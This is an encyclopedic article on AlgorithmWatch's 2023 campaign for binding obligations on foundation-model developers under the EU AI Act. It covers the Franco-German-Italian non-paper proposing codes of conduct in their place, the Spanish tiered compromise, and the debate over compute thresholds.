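# AlgorithmWatch's campaign against exempting foundation models from the EU AI Act

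## The dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiations were due to end, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the large models on which products such as ChatGPT run, follow codes of conduct and at first face no sanctions for breaking them. AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights organisation in Berlin, had been calling for binding duties on these developers since April 2023, and it campaigned against the proposal.

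According to an early page on its site, AlgorithmWatch started as an initiative of Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig. It has been a non-profit company since 2017, and Spielkamp is its executive director. Its *Vision, Mission & Values* statement commits it to exposing harmful uses of algorithmic systems and campaigning for "effective transparency and accountability mechanisms". Its *Transparency & Governance reporting* lists 26 staff, including interns, in June 2026 and names the four bodies that each supplied more than a tenth of the 2025 budget: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, the Schöpflin Stiftung and Germany's federal ministry for education and family affairs. These figures are later than the dispute, so they do not show who funded the work in 2023.

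### A law about uses, and models without one

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament brought the term into the draft law in 2023. In 2022 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, had used the term general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI usable for many purposes, and the final Act uses that term. Many people treated the two as synonyms, though *General-purpose AI*, from the EU's economic and social committee (EESC), lists foundation models as one example of general-purpose AI. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) takes a finer distinction from the Council's definitions, which is useful for understanding the events of November 2023. The model, such as GPT-4, is the trained core. The general-purpose system,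 such as ChatGPT, is what a company builds around the model by adding a user interface and other software.

The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer, whom the Council's text still called the "user", uses a system in a particular setting. The value chain runs from provider to deployer and may include several firms in between, each building on the previous one's work. Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of an EU law in closed negotiations called trilogues.

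The Commission had designed the AI Act as product regulation graded by risk. An annex lists sensitive areas, such as education and law enforcement, and a system meant for a listed use generally counts as high-risk and has to meet strict requirements. Classification therefore depends on a system's purpose, and a foundation model has no particular one. When the Left party asked in the German parliament in August 2023 whether foundation models should count as high-risk, the federal government replied that they lack the concrete purpose that could put them on the list (Bundesregierung, 2023).

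The difficulty remains even when someone gives the model a purpose. The Left had also asked about schools that use ChatGPT in lessons. The government replied that if a school's use fell under the education heading of the annex, the Council's text would make the school the provider of a high-risk system. Whether ordinary classroom use would count depended on the final wording. The school would then have a provider's duties for a model that another company had trained. The institutions kept changing their position on how much of that responsibility should move back up the value chain to the developer. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, Muller (2023) told a committee of the German parliament in May that proposals ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act completely to giving it a status of its own.

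### From the Commission's draft to the Spanish tiers

The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for foundation models. It came closest in a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, under which suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and users further down the supply chain.

The Council developed its position in stages, because its presidency passes to another government every six months. Kohn and van Neerven trace the sequence. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a that kept general-purpose AI itself outside the Act. Duties would arise only when someone sold or used it for an application the Act covered. In 2022 the French presidency put certain duties on general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. (France took a very different position a year later.) The Czech presidency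 then proposed the full set of high-risk obligations.

The position the Council unanimously adopted on 6 December 2022 was softer than this history suggests. According to a summary by Bitkom (2023), the association of Germany's digital industry, the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI only as far as a later implementing act provided, and the Commission would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment. A provider could also avoid the obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

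Parliament took the opposite approach when it voted in June 2023. Its new Article 28b imposed duties on developers of foundation models regardless of risk category, even before anyone had chosen a use for the model. Parliament also wanted providers of generative AI to disclose their use of copyrighted training data. About two weeks after the vote, more than 150 executives, including Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Siemens and Renault, published an open letter against the text. They warned that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their capital (Fortune, 2023).

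Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023 and looked for a middle way. Before the trilogue of 24 October it circulated a plan with three tiers, which European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes:

- All foundation models would carry some transparency requirements.
- "Very capable" foundation models would carry additional ones. The computing power that went into training would decide which models belonged here.
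- Certain widespread general-purpose systems would form the third tier, with thresholds for the number of registered business or retail users.

After that trilogue a tiered solution looked likely, and Parliament had given up its demand for the same rules for every foundation model. Spain then produced a draft on 5 November that would require every provider to document the performance and limits of its model and show compliance with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to enter them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. A provider that licensed a general-purpose system to a firm for a high-risk use would have to give the firm the information it needed to comply. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force,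 while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. AlgorithmWatch objected to the tiers.

The Council then split over foundation models. On Thursday 9 November, France and Germany, supported by Italy, opposed any rules for them in the Telecom Working Party, a technical committee of the Council. On Friday, negotiators from Parliament and the Council met to discuss these models, and Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kohn and van Neerven, who treat the two meetings as one, report that the talks ended two hours early. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, then put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he was back to even odds, as he explained in an interview for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

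### The non-paper of 18 November

On Saturday 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative as a two-page non-paper, an informal position document, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Its premise is that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the application. The governments therefore distinguished between systems and models. They thought rules for general-purpose AI systems fitted the risk-based approach, but they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. The codes could draw on principles that the G7 states had developed in their Hiroshima process and on Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with codes of conduct.

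They also rejected a two-tier approach, without giving a reason in the text. A Reuters report carried in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) gave one. If the rules bound only the large providers, most of them American, customers might trust the smaller European providers less, and those providers would lose business despite their apparent advantage. Reuters attributed the idea of exempting small providers to Parliament's June position, but Article 28b of that position covered foundation models generally. The argument makes more sense as a reply to the tiers Spain proposed.

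Developers would only have to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. A model card describes how a model works, what it can do and its limits. The governments gave examples from existing industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An AI governance body "could" help develop guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer's infringement to that body, which should make any suspected violation public.

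No sanctions would apply at first. A sanction system could follow only after an observation period of unspecified length, and only if others had repeatedly reported breaches that the developer did not correct. It would also require an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. Only breaches of the transparency requirements could lead to sanctions, not security failures, although the governments wanted the cards to address security. "Mandatory" therefore meant that a developer had to publish the card, and publicity was the only stated consequence if it did not. Reuters described the commitments as voluntary but binding on providers that signed up. That is not what the governments wrote, although the practical difference might have been small for the first years.

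Parliament wanted the rules for foundation models in the Act itself and reacted badly to the proposal. "This is a declaration of war," an unnamed official told Euractiv (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that three days before the non-paper, Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs in charge of the file, had mentioned that the matter could be left to a future AI body and to implementing acts, but added that this was "not the desired scenario".

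### The case for self-regulation

The governments' main argument was that risk arises from how a model is used. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe was to be among the leaders. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, a French start-up that develops foundation models, had made the same point on 16 November in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces on his blog. Mensch pointed out that the law bans malware but does not regulate the programming language C, which people can use to write it. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), published a week after Mensch's statement, argued that a model's developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of the applications that others build on it.

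This is a serious argument about liability, since it is hard to hold a company to account for uses it never hears of. It is a weaker argument against any duty at the level of the model. Nobody tests the C language for bias, but in the non-paper the three governments wanted every model card to include the results of bias studies and red-teaming, so they evidently thought there was something in the model worth testing. AlgorithmWatch rejected the claim that risk lies only in the application.

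The complaint about untested rules applied most strongly to the threshold. The European AI Forum, writing on 24 October with the German developer Aleph Alpha and the firms Lengoo and Nyonic, pointed out that there was no accepted definition of a very capable model. They argued that the computing power used to train a model has no bearing on its risk, and that a fixed number would need constant updating and would be easy to get around. Bitkom likewise objected that a model's size does not measure its danger.

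Yet the Forum and its co-signatories were "not opposed to a multi-tiered approach" and proposed one. All developers would document their models and carry out internal red-teaming. Those that published the model, the documentation on its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers of closed models would also need regular external red-teaming before market entry and compliance checks by independent auditors afterwards. Less than four weeks before the non-paper, Aleph Alpha had thus endorsed heavier duties than the German government later proposed.

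The argument with the most signatories was that strict rules would burden European firms. Kohn and van Neerven write that Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors, although Aleph Alpha had just received a funding commitment of 500 million dollars. On 17 November Table.Media reported a letter from the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, against the two-tier regulation. Bitkom backed the three governments on 23 November, and the German AI Association (2023) did so a week later. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), also of 23 November, reports that 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against a target of 75 per cent for 2030, and that barely 3 per cent of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) came from the EU. The unicorn figure is relevant to the argument, but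 the adoption figure concerns firms that use AI, and it is not obvious that lighter duties for developers would raise it. According to The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models*, DigitalEurope also represents American companies, including Apple and Google, and 32 other associations signed its letter.

Both sides cited legal certainty in support of their positions, and the three governments called it "of utmost importance". Tabea Rößner, a Green member of the Bundestag, argued that it favoured regulation. She told the digital committee that only about 15 per cent of companies used AI and that clear rules would make more of them willing to use it. A code of conduct that might be backed by sanctions after an unspecified period seems a poor way to give companies certainty, though it would have spared them untested obligations.

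### What Berlin said, and when

Kohn and van Neerven call the three governments' move a sudden U-turn, and Agence Europe also calls it a U-turn. The parliamentary record only partly supports this description for Germany.

In August the German government had already held that foundation models were not high-risk, and that the Council's rules for general-purpose AI systems dealt with the risks arising from their availability. The non-paper rests on the same two ideas, but the government's position was less settled in August. It described the choice between the Council's approach and Parliament's as a central subject of the trilogue and said it was still examining the question. It was also considering requirements for generative AI, provided that they were proportionate, workable along the value chain and did not discourage European developers.

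By 8 November, the day before the clash in the Council's working party, the German government had put a position in writing. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of that day's digital committee meeting, records Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP thanking the government for addressing foundation models in its statement and for recognising that Europe should not overregulate them. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, confirmed that there was a statement on general-purpose models. The Left proposed a motion to class these models as high-risk, and every other group rejected it, though they did not all want the same alternative. Rößner, whose Greens governed with the FDP and the Social Democrats, asked for a balanced and flexible solution and supported a risk-based approach like that of the Digital Services Act,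 the EU's law on online platforms. The conservative opposition referred to disagreement within the government over AI in a Bundestag motion.

A week later Christmann explained Berlin's position in more detail, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). Berlin wanted the core of the Act to govern the application of models, while their development would be subject to separate regulation on transparency and some general information. She added that this went in the direction of Parliament's proposal and that there was agreement on the need for transparency rules. Her answers gave no indication of the codes of conduct without sanctions that Berlin endorsed three days later. She may already have had them in mind, since "regulation" can include such codes, but a committee member listening on 15 November could reasonably have expected binding rules.

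At the same meeting, Joana Cotar, a member without a parliamentary group, asked about the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were endangering the Act to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied, without mentioning the company, that the government wanted a quick conclusion and the best conditions for those who develop AI models in Europe, and that this was its position "and no other".

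## What AlgorithmWatch asked for before November 2023

AlgorithmWatch had followed the EU's plans for AI since the Commission's 2020 white paper, but in autumn 2022 it was concentrating on the companies and authorities that use AI systems (deployers). Angela Müller (2022), its head of policy and advocacy, complained in *Sachverständigenstellungnahme*, her written statement to the Bundestag's digital committee, that the draft Act dealt too much with providers' duties. She argued that discrimination can come from how and why someone uses a system as well as from biased training data, so deployers should have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before each use. She did not mention general-purpose AI.

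AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations sent the Czech presidency a letter, *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*, on 17 October 2022. Eight days later ten organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament specifically about general-purpose AI. In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), they asked that providers meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, documentation and testing. They argued that several hundred applications can be built on one model and that any failure in the model will reappear in them.

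AlgorithmWatch did not sign this second letter, although six of its co-signatories from the previous week did. That does not prove it disagreed with the letter, and Müller's statement a month earlier suggests that it had other priorities.

### The statement of 17 April 2023

AlgorithmWatch's statement of 17 April 2023 focused on the developers. Its demands came from a policy brief, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues' *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), which HOLO's *AI Experts Release EU Policy Brief* (2023) dates to 13 April. Seven of the eight authors came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, Yale and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The eighth worked independently. Another 55 experts and nine organisations signed the brief. AlgorithmWatch signed as an organisation, and Müller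 and Matthias Spielkamp signed as individuals.

AlgorithmWatch reprinted the five considerations, added notes of its own, and called on the EU's legislators, "especially the German Government", to write them into the Act:

- The Act should define general-purpose AI broadly and not only cover chatbots and language models.
- The models carry inherent risks that nobody can effectively reduce at the application layer, meaning in the products that others build on them.
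- Regulation should therefore cover the whole product cycle, including development.
- Developers should not be able to give up responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer.
- The Act should not endorse narrow tests that companies could treat as a checkbox exercise.

The second and third points rest on the argument that a developer's choices of data and design can build faults into a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. Gebru and colleagues give the examples of models that produce hate speech against minorities and models that memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data and later reproduce them. A firm that builds on such a model inherits the fault, usually without access to the training data or knowledge of what the developer failed to test. The developer has that access, often has far more money, and earns from the applications. A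 law that regulated only applications would therefore place the duty on the party least able to fulfil it.

Gebru and colleagues went further and wrote that these harms will occur however downstream firms modify the model. That seems too strong for hate speech, because a firm can filter what its product displays. It is more convincing for memorised personal data, since a firm cannot easily look for leaks of records it has never seen. But the case for duties on developers holds without this stronger claim, because a developer can correct a fault once, while hundreds of customers would each have to work around it. This argument also answers the three governments' premise that the risks lie in the application, and AlgorithmWatch made the argument seven months before they stated that premise.

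The objection to disclaimers was aimed at the Council's clause on excluding high-risk uses, which made an exception only where a provider had sufficient reason to think that someone might misuse the system. Gebru and colleagues compared such exclusions with privacy notices, which usually fail to inform anyone. They expected developers to add the exclusion as boilerplate and leave customers liable for data and design choices they had no part in. AlgorithmWatch added in a note that businesses and authorities that integrate a model are responsible for how they use it, but that this does not release the developer from responsibility.

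In the fifth consideration, Gebru and colleagues conceded that there was no stable state of the art for evaluating these models, which is close to what the three governments meant by "un-tested norms". But they concluded that the law should require broad scrutiny at the development stage, leave the methods open, and let civil society and researchers help work them out. They wrote that documentation such as model cards should be "only one step in a broader evaluation process", while the non-paper proposed almost no other step.

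### Why AlgorithmWatch did not support a pause

In its April statement, AlgorithmWatch also explained why it did not support *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which had more than 27,000 signatures by early May, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

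Spielkamp thought it extremely unrealistic that AI systems would get out of control, and said such scenarios distract from harm that needs attention now. AlgorithmWatch traced them to longtermism, which it described as an ideology that puts the long-term future first and neglects people alive today. Müller argued that companies had already invested billions, so a pause would not undo effects already under way. Müller also thought a pause would strengthen the companies' monopoly on defining what an "ethical" AI system is, and so serve private interests with no democratic mandate.

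Müller had a point about who would be in charge, because the letter called for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. But the Future of Life Institute had also asked for new regulatory authorities, auditing and liability for harm caused by AI, and had written that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". On 31 March, more than two weeks before AlgorithmWatch's statement, the institute had written in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power also concerned it. It said there that it supported the AI Act, and accepted that better governance would take longer than six months but hoped a pause would help create the political will.

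AlgorithmWatch called the warnings about human extinction "devoid of any foundation" but gave no argument for this, although the institute had cited research on the subject, as well as a paper on the dangers of large language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote. The claim about distraction is hard to test. One small piece of evidence against it is that twelve members of the European Parliament called for rules on a wider range of AI tools on the same day as AlgorithmWatch's statement. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) places their letter after both the experts' policy brief and warnings that AI might become "dangerously powerful".

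The two organisations were closer on the Act itself than the tone suggests. At least four people signed both the pause letter and the five considerations, including the mathematician Olle Häggström and the roboticist Raja Chatila. The Future of Life Institute had signed the October 2022 letter that AlgorithmWatch did not sign, and in its recommendations for the trilogues the institute asked that the Act treat foundation models and generative AI as general-purpose AI (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

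### The policy brief of September 2023

General-purpose AI was a minor topic in AlgorithmWatch's other work that spring. Two days after the April statement, it joined a coalition's appeal to Parliament. Aszódi's (2023) summary of the appeal, in *Civil society statement*, covers deployers, affected people and bans. In its press release on Parliament's June vote, *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch mentioned foundation models only to welcome that they would have to comply with environmental standards.

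More detailed demands followed in September in *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), an eight-page policy brief for the trilogue negotiators. AlgorithmWatch wrote it with the AI, Media and Democracy Lab of the University of Amsterdam after a workshop there with 21 participants. Five were from AlgorithmWatch, and most of the others were academics in fields including law, data science and journalism. Nobody signed the brief, and a footnote says that participants did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Alfred Landecker Foundation supported the workshop and the paper.

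The footnote dates the workshop to July 2023, but AlgorithmWatch's op-ed of 20 November, *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), dates it to September. July is more likely, because AlgorithmWatch had already published and corrected the brief by 15 September.

**Definitions.** AlgorithmWatch and the Lab wanted definitions that an outsider could apply without knowing what the provider intended or how its engineers work. Otherwise a provider could influence whether the rules apply to it by describing its purposes differently. In April AlgorithmWatch had quoted the Council's definition in full as a good model, including the condition that the provider "intended" the system to perform generally applicable functions, but in September it asked the negotiators to remove that reference to intention. It also wanted to limit any special treatment for open-source systems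 to those whose licences cover the model, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training data.

In the brief, AlgorithmWatch and the Lab argued that neither the provider nor the deployer can carry all the responsibility, so each may leave it to the other. They proposed a general principle of shared accountability and a duty of mutual assistance that would apply outside high-risk areas too. Providers would have to set up an easy way to report incidents, and deployers would have to pass on the information that others need to comply. Authorities would check whether the provider's contract terms were fair, since a large provider can often dictate them. The two organizations also wanted the Council's clause on excluding high-risk uses removed.

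**Impact assessments.** Parliament wanted deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before use. AlgorithmWatch and the Lab wanted to extend this duty to providers and deployers of all foundation models and general-purpose systems, each "within their respective sphere of influence". For the school that uses ChatGPT in lessons, OpenAI would examine the foreseeable effects of its training data and development, and the school would examine how the tool affects its pupils. Both would have to consider interests including human dignity, data protection, copyright, workers' rights and the environment, as well as systemic risks to society, and reduce the harms they could foresee. They would repeat the assessment throughout the system's life, including its retirement, and involve representatives of affected people. Those who failed to carry out an assessment would face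 sanctions.

Providers, and at least the deployers of high-risk systems, would also have to publish their assessments, and independent auditors would check them. Researchers and civil society organisations would get access to data under rules modelled on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which opens the data of very large platforms to researchers. These checks matter because a company that assesses its own product has an interest in a good result. Müller had objected for the same reason in 2022 to providers certifying their own high-risk systems.

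This is the most demanding part of the brief and the most exposed to industry's complaint about burdens. Taken literally, it would require a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website to continually assess the chatbot's effects on human dignity and the environment. AlgorithmWatch and the Lab asked negotiators only to "consider the need to differentiate" between larger and smaller deployers, without proposing a threshold or a lighter procedure.

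**Rights for affected people.** People harmed by a system rarely know which company in the value chain caused the fault, so AlgorithmWatch and the Lab wanted them to be able to enforce their rights against any of those companies. They would have the right to have a decision explained, consult a human, obtain an effective remedy, and object to the system's use on them. They could also refuse to let companies train on data from their interactions. Organisations could act on their behalf or demand an investigation themselves. Where someone plausibly alleged harm, the burden of proof would shift to the company, which usually holds the evidence and would have to show that it had done all it reasonably could to prevent the harm.

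**Standards and self-regulation.** EU product law often leaves the details to technical standards, which industry experts largely write. AlgorithmWatch and the Lab thought this approach unsuited to fundamental rights. They wanted the Commission to set the method for impact assessments in a delegated act, a supplementary law that it adopts under powers the main law gives it. Experts, civil society and affected groups would take part, and the Commission could develop common specifications for certain technical questions. The brief rejects self-regulation in a single sentence, saying that recent initiatives of that kind "can be no alternative" to rules made in a democratic process. AlgorithmWatch published the brief two months before the non-paper. The drawback of using a delegated act is that companies would not have known exactly what an assessment required until the Commission had adopted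 it.

### The letter to Buschmann and Habeck

On 28 September AlgorithmWatch approached the German government directly. Spielkamp and Markus Beeko, the secretary general of Amnesty International in Germany, signed an open letter to Marco Buschmann, the justice minister, and Robert Habeck, the economy minister, whose ministries led for Germany in the negotiations. In AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International's *Gewährleisten Sie den Schutz der Menschen und Menschenrechte* (2023) they warned that exceptions under discussion could make much of the Act ineffective, and made five demands:

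- registration of all high-risk AI and its use in an EU database, with no exceptions for police and migration authorities;
- a published fundamental rights impact assessment by deployers before they use a high-risk system;
- no new exceptions to the Commission's definition of high-risk AI;
- no biometric recognition in publicly accessible spaces, whether live or afterwards, as the governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement;
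- no blanket exemption for national security.

None of these is about general-purpose AI. The impact assessment is also narrower than the one in the policy brief of the same month, since it would bind only deployers of high-risk systems.

The demand on general-purpose AI is the last of 18 in the attachment, a civil-society statement that Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023) dates to 12 July. The signatories wanted providers of such systems to have "a clear set of obligations", so that smaller providers and users would not bear duties better suited to the original developers. The demand repeats the April argument in one sentence, without detailing the obligations. *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights*, the announcement by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, summarises the statement but omits this demand.

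Thirteen organisations drafted the statement, including AlgorithmWatch, EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty International. The usual figure of 150 signatories is slightly too high, because the German association D64 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law each appear twice in the list. The broad coalition included digital-rights groups, Human Rights Watch, Transparency International and organisations of migrants, Roma, disabled people, homeless people and sex workers. Many of these groups represent people whom police, border or welfare authorities may monitor with AI, which helps to explain why surveillance takes up so much of the text. All ten signatories of the October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI also signed the statement, except the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society.

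The 150 organisations had therefore backed binding duties for developers only in general terms, and few of them had campaigned on the subject. AlgorithmWatch made much more specific demands in its policy brief, but did not include them in its letter to the two ministers, sent seven weeks before the non-paper.

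## AlgorithmWatch's case against self-regulation in November 2023

On 20 November 2023, two days after France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper, AlgorithmWatch published its op-ed *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger*. AlgorithmWatch wanted to prevent generative AI from escaping all duties under the law (the stowaway) and the dispute over it from defeating the law altogether (the gravedigger). The University of Amsterdam's repository credits the op-ed to L. Naudts, M. Spielkamp, S. Weerts and K. Vieth-Ditlmann. Angela Müller, whose name appears beside the text with Matthias Spielkamp's, was a contact for questions, not an author.

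The four criticised the three governments for being prepared to let the whole Act fail. They also criticised Spain's compromise as too weak. Most of the op-ed is about that compromise, which proposed binding rules, rather than the proposal to do without them.

### The charge against the three governments

AlgorithmWatch wrote that Germany, France and Italy seemed willing to let the negotiations collapse "on the final stretch", presumably to protect companies like Aleph Alpha and Mistral. It called this reckless because the rules for every other kind of AI would fail too, leaving almost 500 million people unprotected.

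There is decent circumstantial evidence for the motive. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch. He also noted that Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, one of its co-founders. O had been Emmanuel Macron's digital economy minister until the year before. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) likewise attributes the governments' change of course to pressure from national AI companies. Anna Christmann had in effect denied this in the Bundestag five days before the op-ed.

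The claim that the governments would let the Act fail is harder to support, because they had put forward an alternative text and Berlin had said it wanted a quick conclusion. But they were certainly taking a risk, since a postponed law might have had to wait a long time. Meyer pointed out that the European elections in June 2024 would bring a new Parliament and a new Commission. Some of the governments' supporters accepted a delay. Bitkom asked for thoroughness before speed, citing the legal uncertainty that the EU's data protection regulation still caused after five years. The German AI Association, which also backed the governments, thought an agreement on 6 December was in everyone's interest.

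### What AlgorithmWatch said about self-regulation

The op-ed does not discuss model cards or "mandatory self-regulation". AlgorithmWatch wrote that some member states wanted to exempt generative AI from "any kind of regulation", which is closer to the position France and Germany took in the Council's working party on 9 November than to the non-paper. The four may have written most of the op-ed before the weekend.

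AlgorithmWatch's only direct criticism of voluntary codes was about who would write them. Spain's text provided for a forum in which the developers of the most capable models would discuss best practices and draw up voluntary codes of conduct. AlgorithmWatch objected that the forum excluded deployers, regulators, civil society organisations, representatives of affected groups, and the researchers and testers who were supposed to find the models' weaknesses. AlgorithmWatch thought their exclusion undermined the legitimacy and usefulness of the Act. Who writes the codes matters even more under the non-paper, which would have made them the only rules for foundation models, whereas Spain wanted them alongside binding duties.

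Two weeks later, Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, made a fuller argument against such codes in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023). He asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. He wrote that companies and public bodies had published so many ethical guidelines for AI that it was hard to keep track of them, and that these guidelines had proved a way to escape legal regulation. He linked to an inventory of them on AlgorithmWatch's website. Bareis overstated the lack of enforcement, since the non-paper left open the possibility of some supervision and later sanctions.

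Bitkom's best argument for self-regulation was that fixed rules in the Act would soon be out of date because models were developing so fast, while a code drawn up with the developers could adapt. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of the Act, and AlgorithmWatch had itself proposed in September that the Commission set the method for impact assessments in a separate legal act. But rapid development is not a reason to do without sanctions, because legislators can put a general duty in the law and leave the details to a document that is easier to change.

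Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. If he was right, the two sides disagreed more about enforcement than about what developers should do.

### Size, compute and social impact

Spain wanted stricter duties for "high-impact" foundation models. Its definition covered models that were trained on large amounts of data, had complexity, capabilities and performance "well above the average", and could spread systemic risks along the value chain. AlgorithmWatch thought these terms were too vague to give companies legal certainty. It also objected that the definition described the model rather than its impact on society, safety or fundamental rights, and that Spain had assumed large models were the source of systemic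 risk.

The complaint about vagueness seems right. The average changes whenever someone releases a new model, and developers could not have told from this wording which duties they would have. The industry group DigitalEurope agreed, writing in its joint letter of 23 November that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". It concluded that the Act should focus on sharing information and let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves. AlgorithmWatch instead wanted better criteria, and it had warned in September that large providers can dictate contract terms to their customers.

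The complaint about impact goes slightly too far, since Spain's definition mentioned systemic risks, though without explaining them. AlgorithmWatch instead wanted the Commission and a new AI Office to develop criteria for a model's potential or foreseeable impact on society, with help from the social sciences and humanities, civil society and affected communities. Impact is a better thing to regulate than size, but nobody can observe it before people use the model, and experts may well disagree about it afterwards. A developer would have found it at least as hard to predict its model's category. The number of users might have been a workable compromise, since it is easy to count and gives some indication of reach. Spain's October plan had used it for widespread systems, but AlgorithmWatch did not propose this in the op-ed.

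Groups worried about the most capable models argued more carefully for technical criteria than Spain did. In *RCG Position Paper*, written for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on catastrophic risks, Bas (2023) proposed a separate category of "frontier models", which regulators would at first identify by the computing power (compute) used to train them. He argued that training compute correlates strongly with a model's performance and is easy to measure and monitor, so it can be an early sign of potentially dangerous capabilities. He suggested an initial threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a tenth of the figure in the final Act. Only seven models exceeded his threshold at the time.

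Bas wanted regulators to revise the threshold regularly. Better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. A growing understanding of existing models and their risks would be a reason to raise it. He also conceded several limits:

- The cost of compute halves roughly every 30 months, so more and more developers can afford to cross a fixed line.
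- Performance on many individual tasks is harder to relate to compute, and on some tasks larger models do worse.
- Some narrow systems that need little compute, such as models for drug discovery or AI-powered malware, also carry significant risks.

He therefore wanted other benchmarks alongside compute.

AlgorithmWatch's main counterexample was an ill-intentioned user who does a lot of harm with an average model, a case Bas's list of limits already allows for. AlgorithmWatch also argued that more data and better performance can make a model safer if the developer handles the data carefully and considers fundamental rights. That may be true, but it does not rule out a threshold for deciding which models independent experts must test. If a large model is safe, the tests should show this, and the developer has lost some time and money. Missing a dangerous small model is the more serious error.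 AlgorithmWatch's objection is therefore a good argument against imposing only basic transparency duties on every model below the threshold, but a weaker argument against having a threshold.

The remaining disagreement is about where the harm lies. Bias, leaks of personal data and poor working conditions for the people who label training data can occur with models of any size, and a high threshold would exclude most models. The risk that a model helps someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks probably depends more on how capable it is. Someone mainly worried about such misuse would find it sensible to demand a lot from a few developers. Bas argued explicitly that narrowing the rules to a handful of providers could justify stricter obligations.

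### Whom the rules should bind

AlgorithmWatch criticised the Spanish text for focusing too much on the responsible behaviour of providers and not properly dividing responsibility between them and the firms that build on their models. This criticism is surprising because AlgorithmWatch's April statement had stressed the duties of developers. The two positions are connected by the September policy brief's principle of shared accountability, under which provider and deployer each answer for their own decisions.

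AlgorithmWatch also complained that providers could still rely on their terms of use to escape responsibility for what customers did with a model, if they made reasonable efforts to detect abuse. It expected this condition to become a "paper tiger" because so many people would use the models.

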